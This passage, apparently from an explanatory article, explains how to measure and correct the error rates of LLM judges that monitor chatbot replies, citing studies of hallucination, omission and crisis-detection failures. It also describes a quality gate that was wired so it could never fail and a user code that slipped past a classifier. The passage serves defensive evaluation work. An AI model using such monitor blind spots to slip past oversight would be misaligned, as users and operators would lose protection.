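To measure recall, someone also has to read conversations that the judge did not flag. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's results. They found a risk in six, and the judge had flagged all six along with five others. Its recall was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Its specificity of 99.2% is much more certain because it is based on the 594 conversations in which clinicians found no risk.

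### Correcting an estimated error rate

If a judge flags 5% of replies, the true error rate could be higher or lower than 5%. The formula given earlier for the share of replies a judge flags can be turned around to estimate the true rate. With flag rate y, recall r and specificity s, the estimated error rate is

x = (y + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It can matter a lot when errors are rare, because false alarms then make up much of the flag rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a recall of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves one of 20% almost unchanged.

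The estimate is much less stable for a judge that misses nearly every error. Suppose GPT-4o-mini flags 0.4% of a service's replies and never raises a false alarm. The formula gives an error rate of 4.3% (0.004 / 0.093) if the judge's recall is 9.3%, and 25% (0.004 / 0.016) if its recall is 1.6%. If its specificity is 99.6% instead of 100%, the estimate is zero, because false alarms could account for every flag. The balanced sample was far too small to distinguish between those two specificities.

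If the flag rate is zero, the formula can't help. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects in them. Applying the formula here would give a corrected error rate of zero or less.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this failure to the way the developers had connected the system rather than to the judge, which often flagged the problems. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes could not make the gate fail because the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The scoring form also had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the judge's 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts ended up under "brand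 voice".

### How precise the correction is

The recall and specificity in the formula are themselves estimates from a labelled calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)²·s(1 − s)/m₀ + x²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²,

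where n is the number of live replies the judge has read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and erroneous replies in the calibration set. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction.

A judge can read a huge number of replies cheaply, which can make the first term very small. The other two terms depend on human labels. When errors are rare, x² is tiny and (1 − x)² is close to 1, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity. An operator therefore needs many labelled clean replies to estimate the error rate, and many labelled errors to measure recall.

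When the true hallucination rate is 1.97%, a calibration set with 87 clean replies lets the trained classifier estimate that rate with a margin of about 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful. Using all 4,331 clean replies in the custom dataset narrows the margin to about 2.5 points. But if people have labelled a random sample of 4,418 replies, counting the hallucinations gives 1.97% with a margin of 0.4 points, so the judge adds nothing in this case.

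Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. Under this condition, if 2% of replies contain errors and the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 98%. A judge that never raised false alarms would need a recall of only slightly over 50%, so specificity is again the harder requirement. They tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

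### When the live data are different

The correction still works if errors are more or less common in the live service than in the calibration set, as long as the judge's recall and specificity are the same in both. Some other methods lack this advantage. Basic prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the average gap between human labels and judge flags in the calibration set to the live flag rate. In the balanced hallucination sample, GPT-4o-mini missed 79 hallucinations in 174 replies, a gap of 45 points. If the true hallucination rate in live data were 2%, adding that gap to the flag rate would give an estimate of about 46%.

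But the Rogan–Gladen correction fails if recall or specificity changes. In the example above, an operator who had measured a recall of 9.3% would report an error rate of 4.3%, even if recall in the live service was 1.6% and the true error rate was 25%.

A judge's accuracy can change when only the chatbot changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B judge two smaller models' answers to biology exam questions. Youden's J, the denominator of the correction, was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected estimate put it 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration widened that gap to 22 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

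Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +35 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low. That seems right, since no formula can recover much information from a judge that barely separates good answers from bad.

### Error rates differ by topic

In the stress test by Ni and colleagues, 6.5% of Llama 3.3's 2,075 replies contained hallucinations and 13.2% had omissions overall, but both rates varied widely by topic. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from chosen combinations of user background, topic, situation and tone. The table shows five of the ten topics. The last column is calculated by assuming that the trained classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate on every topic.

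| Topic | Replies | Hallucinations | Omissions | Classifier's hallucination flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% | 29% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% | 21% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% | 13% |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 2.2% | 8.7% | 7% |
| Administrative and legal | 98 | 0% | 6.1% | 0% |

Omissions were far more common in replies to crisis prompts than in replies to any other kind of prompt, but hallucinations were less common than average. An operator who checked only for hallucinations would conclude that the chatbot was fairly safe in a crisis, even though more than a third of its crisis replies left out something important.

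Failure rates from a stress test don't show how often a live service fails, and the topic may not be what causes the differences between them. When the researchers compared failures with other prompts matched on background, situation and tone, the topics no longer differed clearly. This hardly matters to an operator, because users in crisis get the incomplete replies whatever the reason.

### How to validate a judge

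No published score can replace a test on the service's own replies. The evidence suggests a procedure like this:

1. **Label a random sample of live replies.** At least two qualified people should label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict. One person is not enough. When two annotators independently checked 80 of the ordering chatbot's conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common.
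2. **Collect enough errors.** If a judge catches 14 of 20 errors, the 95% interval for its recall is roughly 48% to 85%. If it catches 70 of 100, the interval is 60% to 78%. At a hallucination rate of 1.97%, finding 100 hallucinations takes about 5,100 labelled replies. Labelling only flagged replies doesn't avoid this cost, because the errors the judge missed are all among the others.
3. **Choose the threshold on one part of the data and test it on another.** Both parts should come from the service itself, since thresholds chosen on the edited medical notes failed on notes from commercial scribes.
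4. **Report scores separately for each risk group.** Crisis conversations may be too rare in a random sample, so the operator should label extra ones. Those extra cases should not count towards the overall error rate unless the operator weights them back to their normal share.
5. **Test omissions separately.** A judge that finds false statements may still fail to notice missing ones. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, most false alarms about incomplete replies concerned gaps that clinicians did not consider essential, so the prompt should list what a reply must contain in each situation.
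6. **Test the whole system.** The operator can insert replies with known errors and see whether the system actually blocks them or sends them to a reviewer. A test like this would have exposed the disconnected gate in the ordering chatbot.
7. **Repeat the test after every change** to the chatbot, the judge or the prompt. When Lyu and colleagues revised their rules and reworded a prompt, the share of borderline replies their system blocked rose from 6% to 16%, mostly because of the new wording.
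8. **Keep reading unflagged replies.** A small random sample each month can reveal new kinds of error that the judge doesn't recognise.

The labelling in the second step is expensive, and a small service may never find 100 hallucinations, but it can still publish the interval it has. For a result of six out of six, for example, reporting "between 54% and 100%" is more useful than reporting "100%".

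US authorities have discussed checks of this kind, but the official documents cited here are not binding. The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices, asked for comments by October 19 on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after they go on sale. At an earlier FDA advisory committee meeting, a speaker said AI therapy devices might fail to identify a crisis and called for robust monitoring after release. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models.

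### One layer among several

An imperfect judge can still be worth having if it catches errors that all other safeguards miss. Ash has several layers of protection. Its developers trained the chatbot to offer crisis resources, a separate classifier screens the user's messages, and the judge and clinicians check conversations afterwards. Across the 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with a suicide or self-harm risk that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

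One user invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave the user crisis resources.

The judge helped by finding the three conversations in which both other layers had failed. There may have been more. The random sample of 600 contained no such failures, but this rules out only a rate above about 0.5%, or 100 conversations in 20,000. Layers help most when they fail on different conversations, so a new judge's recall matters most on errors that the existing layers miss. An operator can measure this by scoring the judge on those errors alone, although there will be even fewer of them.

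Zhang and colleagues suggest using a judge as a "regression floor", a cheap test that runs all the time and catches known errors if they come back. A judge with low recall can do this reasonably well if it reliably detects those errors, but people still have to look for new ones. Hussain and colleagues likewise write that their classifier should supplement rather than replace professional oversight.

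By this standard, even GPT-4o-mini, with 9.3% recall, might be worth running. If it really raises no false alarms, reviewers would read 183 of every 100,000 replies and find a hallucination in each. If its false-positive rate is 4%, they would read about 4,100 to find the same 183. Either way, about 1.8% of the replies it passed would contain a hallucination, nearly the same rate as before the check. The operator therefore could not safely cut back on any other protection.
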